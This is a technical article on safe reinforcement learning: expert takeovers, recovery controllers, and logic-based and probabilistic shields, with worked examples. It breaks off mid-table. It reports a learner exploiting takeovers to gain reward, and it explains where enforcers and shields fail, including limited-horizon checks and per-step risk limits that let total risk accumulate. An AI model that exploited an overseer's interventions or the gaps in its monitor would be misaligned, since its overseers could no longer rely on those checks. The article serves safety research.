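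The proof applies even to vehicles that settle by themselves after a disturbance. It uses two such vehicles that need different corrections, so a policy that suits one destabilises the other. The recordings don't show which vehicle the learner has, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the teacher well on them will fail on one of the two. If the vehicle is unstable by itself, no method that uses only recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

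More complex policies can avoid the result for stable vehicles, for instance by committing to several actions at a time. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states also limit copying errors, even with plain cloning. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. The benefit of varied recordings is consistent with earlier experience with ALVINN's shifted images and Smart and Kaelbling's deliberately sloppy joystick driving.

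Human teachers also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher who sometimes takes a random action instead of the intended one, and a learner that has to match the intended actions. If 5% of actions are replaced, only about one 100-step recording in 170 is free of slips. The researchers prove that the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task, since a slip in a recorded drive changes everything that follows. The number grows polynomially if the learner acts and the teacher only labels the states it reaches, because each slip then spoils just one label. Their experiments used arithmetic and language models, but the argument would also apply to a distracted driver.

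### A teacher who takes the wheel

DAgger can put the vehicle in danger while it collects labels. As Bagnell describes it, the teacher's preferred steering goes into the data set, but the vehicle does not carry it out. To learn how to return from the edge, the learner has to drive to the edge, and if its own next action is wrong, it goes over. The racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall. Ross and colleagues let the teacher control some randomly chosen steps in early rounds, but those steps need not be the dangerous ones.

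Later variants control more carefully whether the teacher or the learner acts. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the whole family as one loop in which the teacher and the learner each propose an action, a rule determines which one the robot executes, and the teacher's proposal is always added to the data. In HG-DAgger, an earlier variant, a human takes over, brings the vehicle back to safety and then returns control.

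Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, combined such takeovers with reinforcement learning. The teacher in their main experiments, which they call the expert, is a policy rather than a person. They had trained it beforehand with large amounts of simulated driving and extra penalties for danger. The results for their method, EGPO, therefore show what a learner can gain from a competent driver, but don't count the experience needed to train that driver.

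At each step, an enforcer checks how likely the teacher would be to take the learner's proposed action. If the likelihood is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the teacher acts, and the program records an intervention. Dangerous actions should have a low likelihood if the teacher rarely takes them.

Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures in training, with later failures discounted:

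ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + Kγ/(1 − γ)]

Here ε is the teacher's own chance of an unsafe action at each step, γ is the discount factor, and K measures how wide a range of actions the enforcer accepts. A more careful teacher or a stricter threshold lowers the limit. But with ε = 0.0001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the limit is still 1.2 failures, far above the teacher's own discounted total, which would be 0.01.

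A learner can also collect rewards by provoking takeovers, because the teacher drives well and the car earns high rewards while the teacher is in control. Peng and colleagues guard against this by capping the number of interventions, using the same kind of self-adjusting penalty that enforces a limit on average cost. Without the cap, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road and completed no trips when tested alone. Another term in training raises the estimated value of the teacher's actions during takeovers and lowers that of the learner's alternatives.

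The tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads, traffic and obstacles. Learners trained on 100 scenes and then drove alone in 50 new ones. EGPO practiced for about 200,000 steps, equivalent to 11 hours of driving, while the methods that learned from the teacher's data without takeovers had 250,000 steps of that data.

| Method | Source of learning | Trips completed | Collision cost per trip |
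|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Earlier large-scale training | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | Own driving plus takeovers | 85% | 0.56 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Teacher's recordings and rewards | 72% | 0.24 |
| DAgger | Teacher's recordings and labels | 66% | 0.67 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Own driving, with a cap on average cost | 65% | 2.21 |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher's recordings | 57% | 0.13 |

Imitation alone produced the fewest collisions and the fewest completed trips in this table. The cloned policy averaged only 15 km/h, against 27.5 km/h for EGPO, so some of its safety came from driving slowly and not finishing trips. Adding reinforcement learning raised the learner's completion rate to the teacher's, with less than half the teacher's collision cost. During training, EGPO's collision cost stayed close to zero. Most of the benefit came from the takeovers, since the learner still completed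 79% of its trips when the driving reward was set to zero throughout.

Peng and colleagues also tried an enforcer with a written rule that called in the teacher whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. The completion rate fell to 57%. They explain that it is hard to list rules for every dangerous situation. But a simple distance rule is a weak test of written constraints, and a more careful rule might have done better.

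### A human supervisor

In a small additional experiment, a staff member supervised the learner on a single simulated map, keeping their hands on a steering wheel and pressing a paddle to take over. After 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving, the learner completed 90% of its test trips, compared with 95% for the human driver. SAC-Lagrangian reached 94% without a supervisor, but it needed 185,000 steps, and its total collision cost in training was 452, compared with about 6 for the supervised learner.

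Peng and colleagues then had the human record 15,000 steps of ordinary driving for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy completed no trips, although the human had done far more driving than in the supervised run, where the learner took most of the steps. The result is preliminary because the experiment used only one supervisor and one map. The supervised run required someone to watch every second. An earlier experiment with Atari games had tried to reduce this work by training a classifier to replace the human overseer.

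### Whose actions the learner trains on

Takeovers create a statistical problem for many reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and its calculation assumes that the current policy chose those actions. If a teacher steered the car back from the edge, an ordinary update treats that steering as the policy's own choice. This biases the update and moves the policy in the wrong direction.

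The usual correction reweights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the rescuer's. A controller that always outputs the same action in a given state has no probability density over continuous actions, so the ratio is undefined.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, remove the rescuer's actions from the calculation. They study robots with a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that designers have marked as safe. The probability of a whole run is a product of three kinds of factor: the learner's action probabilities while it is in control, the controller's while it is in control, and the environment's responses. Only the learner's factors change when training adjusts the policy. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the other terms vanish from the gradient, which is the direction in which training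 should move the policy:

gradient = average of [return × sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the learner's own steps]

Suppose the learner acts in steps 1 to 6 of a run, the controller in steps 7 to 9 and the learner again in step 10. The update adjusts the policy only for the learner's seven steps. The return still covers the whole run, so if the controller's rescue fails, the learner's actions that made it necessary become less likely.

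This estimate is unbiased for the combined performance of learner and controller, but the learner may perform worse alone if it still relies on the controller to take over. The proof also requires a fixed takeover rule that depends only on the state. EGPO's enforcer also uses the proposed action, and a human supervisor may grow more relaxed as the learner improves, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to either.

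A learner that discards the rescue controller's steps can't learn from them. SafeExplorer therefore adds a term for imitating the controller's actions, but only those from successful rescues. It also uses what happened after each rescue began to calculate the value of the starting state. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking robots, with ten training runs each. The rescue controllers were trained policies, and no people took part.

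| Robot | Falls in training, PPO | Falls in training, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction counting the controller's own training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column matters if the controller also has to learn on the real robot. SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward in all three cases. The corrected gradient doesn't fully explain this, because without the other additions it gave the lowest reward of any tested variant on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the controller completed only 70% to 91% of its rescues in replayed tests, and imitating only the successful rescues was decisive. Without that filter, no variant reached the target reward in more than two of the ten runs.

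With the controller switched off after training, the Ant policy fell 90 times in the evaluation, compared with 939 for PPO. But a sufficiently poor controller is worse than none. On Walker2D, another simulated robot, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the learner from mastering the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller keeps the robot from falling before using it in training.

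## A water tank: computing a shield from written rules

The recovery controllers in SafeExplorer were trained policies, so their rescues were not guaranteed to succeed. If engineers can write down the rules and a rough model of the system, a program can compute an enforcer that provably keeps the rules as long as the system behaves as the model allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to reinforcement learning and explained it with a hot water tank.

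A heater keeps the water in the tank warm. Its energy use depends on the water level, but the engineers don't know exactly how, so a learner has to find the economical levels by trial. Once a second, it opens or closes the inflow valve. The engineers do know these facts:

- The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry.
- When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. When it is closed, nothing flows in.
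- Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and the learner has no control over the amount.
- To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

A simple cut-off, such as closing the valve at 98 litres, isn't enough, because a valve that opened a second ago has to stay open for two more seconds, and up to 4 litres will still flow in. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

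### The rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic, so that a formula is true or false of a whole sequence of steps. If p and q are simple statements such as "the valve is open", then:

- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true.

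The tank needs only X and G, along with the usual signs for "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→).

| Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|
| The tank never runs dry | G(level > 0) |
| The tank never overflows | G(level < 100) |
| A valve that closes stays closed for at least three seconds | G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) |
| A valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds | G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)) |

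The third formula applies at every step. If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The sequence open, close, close, open breaks this rule at its last step.

All four rules are safety properties, which means that a run that breaks one does so at a definite moment, such as when the tank overflows, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The tank is full at some point", or F(level = 99), is not a safety property, because a tank that isn't full yet may still fill up. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues covers only safety properties.

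### Turning the rules into a game

A program first translates the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states with an arrow for each thing that can happen next. Any step that breaks a rule leads to an error state. The automaton for the tank needs six other states, one for each combination of the valve's position (open or closed) and how long it has been in that position (one second, two seconds, or three or more).

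A second automaton describes the tank. It sorts the water level into 100 one-litre bands, numbered 0 to 99, and lists how the level can change in a second:

valve open: from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0 = +2 litres

valve closed: from 0 − 1 = −1 to 0 − 0 = 0 litres

This model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, leaves out the heater and its energy use and has no probabilities. It must include every change that happens in the real tank, but it may also include some that never do. Water levels are in whole litres, so the safe levels in the model are 1 to 99.

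Pairing each of the six valve states with each of the 100 levels gives 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues add the error state and a "paradise state", which represents any behaviour that the model rules out. The result is a two-player game with 602 states. The controller picks the valve setting, and the environment picks any change in level that the model allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state.

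Treating the environment as an opponent is pessimistic, because households don't deliberately flood their boilers. But a strategy that is safe against an opponent is safe for every pattern of water use, so nobody has to estimate how likely each pattern is.

### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The program finds it by working backwards:

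1. Start with all the states in which no rule has yet been broken.
2. Remove every state in which each valve setting could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The tank is small enough to do this by hand. Leaving out level 0, there are 6 × 99 = 594 states. The first round removes six. At level 1, a valve that closed one or two seconds ago must stay closed, so the tank may run dry. At levels 98 and 99, a valve that opened one or two seconds ago must stay open, so the tank may overflow.

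The second round removes three more states, because each can lead to a state removed in the first round. They are level 2 with the valve closed for one second, and levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second. The third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends with 585 winning states.

| Valve setting so far | Winning levels |
|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 1 to 95 |
| Open for 2 seconds | 1 to 97 |
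| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 3 to 99 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 99 |

The shield allows a valve setting only if every state it could lead to is in the winning region. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, with a gain of up to 2 litres in each:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99, which is safe

94 + 3 × 2 = 100, which is an overflow

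The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93. Closing it commits the tank to three seconds in which it can lose up to 1 litre each:

4 − 3 × 1 = 1, which is safe

3 − 3 × 1 = 0, which is dry

So the shield also forbids closing the valve below level 4. If the valve is already closed when the level reaches 1, the shield opens it and keeps it open until the level is at least 4. At levels 98 and 99, the shield closes the valve if it has been open for three seconds. Between 4 and 93, the learner can take any action the three-second rule allows, so it can search most of the tank's range for economical levels.

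The same calculation can show that a set of rules is impossible to keep. Suppose the highest safe level were 6 litres instead of 99. The tank may run dry if the valve stays closed, so the valve has to open eventually, but opening it even at 1 litre could raise the level to 7. The winning region would be empty, and the engineers would learn this before training began.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) notes that the time needed to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to its number of states and transitions. But the number of states multiplies as the model grows. Two such tanks sharing one set of rules would need about 600 × 600 = 360,000 states, and three would need 216 million. Shields remain practical to compute because the model can omit anything irrelevant to the rules, however complicated the learner's task is.

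### Before the learner or after it

Bloem and colleagues had invented shields for computer hardware. One of their examples is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. The full controller may also use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, which can make it too complex to verify, but a shield has to check only these three rules.

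A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules, but it would never let anyone cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore required minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield must change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Their program produced a suitable traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second.

That shield corrects the output of a finished design. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield when the system is still learning.

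A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding. On the loading dock, the list for an edge square would contain north, east and west. The learner could still make a tenth of its moves at random, and its risk of going over the edge would fall from 92% in 100 steps to zero. The learning algorithm must be able to work with a list that changes from step to step.

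In post-posed shielding, the shield acts after the learner. The learner chooses any action, and the shield replaces it only if it is unsafe. This also works with a policy that has finished training, and the learner needs no information about the shield. The replacement is safe but otherwise arbitrary, so it may be a poor choice for the task. To reduce this problem, the learner can rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

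When the shield replaces an action, it is unclear what the learner should conclude about the action it originally chose. Suppose the level is 95, the valve has been closed for a while, and the learner asks to open it. The shield keeps it closed, and the learner receives a reward based on the energy used in that second. The learner can update its estimate for "closed" as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for "open".

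One option is to penalize the learner for requesting "open" at level 95, which teaches it to avoid that action without the tank ever overflowing. The other is to give "open" the reward that actually followed. The learner then treats the shield as part of the environment, where requesting "open" at level 95 results in a closed valve. It has no reason to stop making the request, so its final policy may contain many unsafe requests that have caused no harm only because the shield blocked them.

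The shield has to stay on after training in either case. Even with penalties, the final policy may contain unsafe actions, because the learner may not have visited every dangerous state or may have generalised badly between them.

A learner that chooses from a list of safe actions also needs its shield because, like a learner trained only on good demonstrations, it has no experience of unsafe actions. On the dock, where every move loses a point, its estimates for the moves it has tried may be negative while its estimate for the fatal move is still zero. If someone switched off the shield, going over the edge could look like the best option.

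### What the proofs establish

The proof of correctness follows from how the program builds the winning region. The tank starts inside the region, and every action the shield allows keeps it there, whatever the environment does. No state in the region breaks a rule, so no rule is ever broken. Each state in the region also has at least one allowed action, so the shield never has to block every action. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works or how much it has learned, so it applies from the first second of training.

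The shield meets the minimum interference requirement because it forbids only what any shield must forbid to guarantee safety for every tank that fits the model. For example, it forbids opening the valve at 94. The model allows three seconds with 2 litres flowing in and none flowing out, so this sequence could have some chance of occurring in a real tank that fits the model and everything observed so far. In that tank, opening the valve would create a risk that no later action could remove.

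The shield's interference is minimal only for the model it is given. If at least half a litre a second always flowed out of the real tank, the level could rise by at most 1.5 litres a second, and opening the valve at 94 litres would raise it to at most 98.5. The shield would still block opening the valve at that level until someone gave it a more precise model.

The convergence argument treats the tank and the shield together as a new Markov decision process. Any algorithm that finds the best policy for such processes in general will also find it here, where "best" means best among the policies the shield permits. Two conditions apply:

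- The learner must see the shield's state. At 50 litres with the valve open, a request to close it succeeds if the valve has been open for three seconds and fails if it has been open for one. A learner that saw only the water level would get different results from the same request, and the Markov assumption would not hold. Rules that concern only the current moment usually need no such extra information.
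- If the learner's ranking contains no safe action, the shield must choose the replacement with probabilities that stay the same throughout training.

Many learners that use neural networks have no general proof of convergence even without a shield, and adding one doesn't supply it.

### Experiments with five tasks

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on an ordinary desktop computer, with all the tasks in simulation.

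| Task | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | Don't hit walls; don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't hit walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | No violations; one version found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
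| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not reported | No violations, about the same reward |
| Water tank | The four rules above | Under 1 second | Reached the best policy much sooner |

On the grids, the robot earned a reward for visiting coloured areas in a set order. It used tabular Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a robot without a shield, giving it a large penalty for unsafe moves. It never reached the highest reward, but a robot with a shield did, as did an unshielded one with an ordinary penalty.

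Tests on the larger grid varied whether the learner submitted one choice or a ranking of three, and whether it was penalized for blocked choices. The learner found the best path only when it ranked three choices and received no penalties. It also learns more from a blocked ranking, because it can update up to four estimates at once: one for each of its three choices and one for the action that the shield picked.

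At each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A neural network received its position and heading and chose one of eight directions. The shield received only the sides on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. That margin is reasonable because a car heading straight for a wall needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it. The learner without a shield improved steadily but was still crashing at the end of training.

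In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the game's simulator. A shield for a real submarine would need reliable sensors for all three. In the tank experiment, over 1,000 episodes, both Q-learning and Sarsa found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded versions found it considerably earlier.

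The lack of violations was expected, since the proof guarantees it when the model is right, and the model was exact in the grid worlds. The more informative result is that the shields didn't slow learning in any of the five tasks and sped it up in most of them. The experiments don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

Two rules for one Atari game are also a small sample. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues later wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and found that the best available learners violated most of them. Their shield needs no hand-written model because it uses the game's emulator to try out actions a limited number of steps ahead. The shield made the learners safer overall, but a limited search can miss a violation that an action causes after the last step checked. In the tank, a search two seconds ahead would approve opening the valve at 94 because the level could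 reach only 98 in that time, but the tank would overflow in the third second.

### What an enforcer can guarantee in principle

Computer security researchers had already studied which rules an enforcer can impose on a program. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor sees a single run, and only the part that has already happened. This limits it in three ways:

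- It can't enforce a rule that compares different runs. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on what its output would have been if the secret had been different.
- It can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will make up for it later, because the program may stop first.
- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so a monitor of this kind can't enforce anything else. Schneider also showed that it can't enforce every safety property. His example is a rule that no user may wait longer than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which the monitor can't enforce because time keeps passing after it stops the program. The tank has a similar problem, since water keeps flowing in if a monitor halts the controller while the valve is open. Refusing bad commands isn't enough either, because when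 the water is at level 1 and the valve is closed, someone or something has to open the valve.

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker worked out the exact limit for a monitor that can intercept a program's every action but can respond only by halting the program. Such a monitor can enforce every safety property that an algorithm can check and that a run with no actions satisfies, and no other properties.

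Ligatti and colleagues then proved that monitors can enforce more rules if they can also suppress and insert actions. They call these monitors edit automata. For example, a rule might say that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program doesn't help here, because a run without an audit so far may still include one later. An edit automaton can hold back the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect. When the audit comes, the automaton releases them all. If it never comes, the actions never take effect, so the rule still holds.

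The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. All safety properties and some rules about what must eventually happen are of this kind. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not an infinite renewal property, because a program can have at least one file open at every moment and still eventually close each one.

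Holding actions back works well for database entries, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that it fails if the program needs a response from outside, such as a reply to an email, or if the effect of an action depends on when it happens. Valve commands have the second problem, because the water level would change before the monitor released them. When a learner controls a machine, the monitor's useful extra power is substituting a different action immediately.

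A shield also has a model of what may happen next, which Schneider excluded from his analysis. The model lets the shield act while a violation is still avoidable. A monitor without one could detect that the tank was at 94 litres, but couldn't predict that opening the valve would lead to an overflow three seconds later. The model doesn't extend the method of Alshiekh and colleagues beyond safety properties.

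### When the rules or the model are wrong

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. The proof covers only the written rules, in an environment that fits the model. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 may bring the level to 102. If the gauge reads 2 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open at a true level of 95, and the tank may overflow at 101.

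After such a mismatch, the game moves to the paradise state, where the controller has won whatever it does next. Suppose a pipe cracks and the level drops by 5 litres in a second, which the model rules out. The shield then stops blocking actions, even though the tank is no longer behaving as expected. This is consistent with the proof, which only requires the shield to work in environments that fit the model. Engineers would have to add an alarm or a cautious fallback separately.

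The rules can also be incomplete. None of the four covers temperature, so if the most economical level left the water too cool to use, the shield would not intervene. Even a rule that covers the right subject may define its terms too narrowly. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message. He adds that the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor.

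The same limit applies to enforcers for language-model agents, which carry out tasks in software. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, found that a program can block forbidden steps whether or not the agent obeys, but it needs a correct record of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of their method is its need for a model. They argue that this need is unavoidable, for much the same reason that García and Fernández gave for relying on outside knowledge in general.

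Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write that shielding is well established but has seen limited use because it requires expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. They extended their shield-building program, Tempest, to work with ordinary reinforcement learning software and provided ready-made models for Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds. This makes shields easier to try out, but the owner of a real tank would still need someone to build a model of it.

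Rare failures are also a problem for worst-case reasoning. Suppose about once in a million openings, the valve sticks open for two minutes, long enough to add up to 240 litres. If the engineers include this failure in the model, every opening could cause an overflow and never opening the valve could let the tank run dry, so the winning region is empty. If they leave it out, the guarantee is false. Shields that weigh the probabilities of outcomes can handle such cases. Other shields, such as those in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), use models learned from data.

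## A slippery grid world: shields when outcomes are uncertain

Probabilistic shields can accept a small risk where the water tank's worst-case shield would leave the controller with no winning move. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate them on a grid world in which a robot must cross slippery tiles near lava to reach a goal. Each slippery tile tilts north or south, and the robot slides that way with probability 0.1, whatever move it chose. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava.

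A simplified version is small enough to work out by hand. Three rows of slippery tiles lie between firm ground to the north and lava to the south. The tiles all tilt south, so on each move the robot has a 10% chance of sliding one row south instead of moving as it chose. An opponent who controlled the slides could push the robot from the top row into the lava in three moves, so the winning region excludes the whole slope. If the goal lies across the slope, a shield of the earlier kind never lets the robot reach it. If the robot starts on the slope, no action passes the shield's test.

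### The lowest achievable risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the opponent with known probabilities. Its shield calculates each action's risk, the probability of an accident if the robot takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

On the slope, the safest behaviour is always to head north. The lowest achievable risk in each row depends on the rows next to it:

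bottom = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × middle

middle = 0.1 × bottom + 0.9 × top

top = 0.1 × middle + 0.9 × 0

The solution is 11.1% for the bottom row, 1.22% for the middle and 0.122% for the top. A program can find these numbers by starting all three at zero and applying the equations repeatedly until the values settle. Stopping early leaves the estimates slightly too low, so Pranger and Könighofer's program, Tempest, uses algorithms with a proven bound on the error.

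The risk of any single move follows from the same numbers. A step east from the top row ends in the middle row 10% of the time and in the top row otherwise, so its risk is 0.1 × 1.22% + 0.9 × 0.122%, or 0.23%.

| Position | North | East or west | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | 0 | 0 | 0.12% |
| Top row | 0.12% | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| Middle row | 1.2% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Bottom row, next to the lava | 11% | 20% | 100% |

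With a threshold of 1%, the robot may step onto the slope and walk along the top row, but it may not choose to go further down. If it slides into the middle row, even the safest move carries a 1.2% risk, so no move meets the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then falls back on the least risky action, which is to move north. A threshold of 0.1% keeps the robot off the slope entirely.

Jansen and colleagues avoided the problem of empty lists by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action if

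δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk available in that state

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, but the rule gives odd results on the slope. Next to the lava it permits a sideways step with a 20% risk, because the best alternative already carries 11%. On firm ground it forbids even the 0.12% step onto the top row, since twice zero is still zero. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, saw the same thing in their tests. Each of their test problems had some policy with no risk at all, and the relative rule blocked every risky action whatever the value of δ.

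### What the shields did in training

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. A program first learned how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. For one maze, a full model would have had about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not safety, reduced this to about 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately. Over 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the learner won 84% of games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Several ghosts can surround Pac-Man so slowly that it is already too late to escape when the danger comes within the shield's ten-step range.

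A limited horizon is still hard to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so over unlimited time nearly every action looks unacceptable. They suggest using the length of the mission or the expected battery life as the horizon.

On the slippery cliff, Pranger and Könighofer compared shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% against no shield, averaging five training runs for each. With either shield, the learner earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

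Könighofer and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated delivery drone, which the wind pushed off course with a probability of 5%. Their shields used a 20-step horizon and risk thresholds of 0, 3% and 5%. Lower thresholds gave fewer collisions. The drone learned faster and earned more with the 3% and 5% shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Without a shield, it settled on the shortest and narrowest gap between buildings. The zero-risk shield forced a long detour around the buildings, while the other two allowed a route between them with a little more clearance.

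Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model automatically for worlds built with their extension of Minigrid, and users can change the threshold afterwards without a new calculation. But the program has to list every state individually, so it only works for small state spaces.

### Why a limit per step doesn't limit the total

If every step carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of an accident within 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A shield with a 1% threshold can allow this because it calculates the risk of each step as if the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards. At the next step, the robot can take another risk, which the shield evaluates in the same way.

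Suppose the robot moves east and west along the top row under the 1% shield. Each sideways step has a 10% chance of a slide into the middle row. From there the shield steers the robot north, but there is a 1.1% chance that further slides carry it into the lava before it gets back to the top. Each sideways step therefore has about a 0.11% chance of leading to the lava. After 200 such steps, all allowed by the shield, the chance that the robot has ended in the lava is about 20%, and after 1,000 it is 67%.

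Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this with a four-step example. At each step the learner can take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the total risk must stay within 10%. Any policy that takes the risky action at most once complies. A shield that only checks whether the limit is still achievable from the current step onward will allow the risky action all four times, which brings the total risk to 34%. Banning the risky action would work here, but in other problems it would leave the learner with no action to take. A shield could also record past risks and block the risky action after its first use. They chose not to do this because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise the learner for risks that did no harm.

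Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter calculation that assumes the learner makes the worst possible decisions after the current step. This would give a real guarantee, but on the slope the worst decision is to walk into the lava, so every action would have a risk of 100%, even on firm ground.

### What safety costs in freedom

The water tank's shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always do both when the permitted risk is strictly between 0 and 1.

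Their proof uses only five states. A robot on a ridge slides left or right with equal probability. On either side, it can take a harmless action or one that always ends in lava. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left and a policy that takes it only on the right each have a risk of exactly 50%, so both are safe by this standard. A policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 100%.

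Now the robot is on the left and proposes the fatal action. The shield has a record of this run only, which doesn't show what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the left. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action on the right, and then it interferes with the policy that is reckless only there.

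Heck and colleagues then describe shields that are possible. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have behaved perfectly on the paths it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk at each step of the actual path, weighted by the chance of reaching that step, and steps in once the sum exceeds the limit. On the ridge, the fatal action on the left adds 0.5 × 100% = 50%, which is just within the limit. The same holds on the right, so the shield allows both actions and the total risk can reach 100%. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths. It is always safe, but it blocks both fatal actions on the ridge, and in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that accepts no risk.

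Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. One such shield permits the fatal action on the left but never on the right. The designer has to decide which freedom to keep, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either side.

A program can build towards such a shield from a log of what the learner has tried. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. Then it goes through the logged choices one at a time and permits each one if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. The order matters, because accepting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one. The program can also do this while the learner is acting, if it changes the shield only between episodes. Changes during an episode would bring back the problem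 on the ridge, because each run would add the fatal action on whichever side it took.

Heck and colleagues measured this drawback in a simulated drone delivery task. The drone's policy was designed to earn reward without regard to safety, and the limit on the total risk of a crash was 20%.

| Shield | Share of proposed actions allowed | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% |
| No risk accepted | 21% | 0% |
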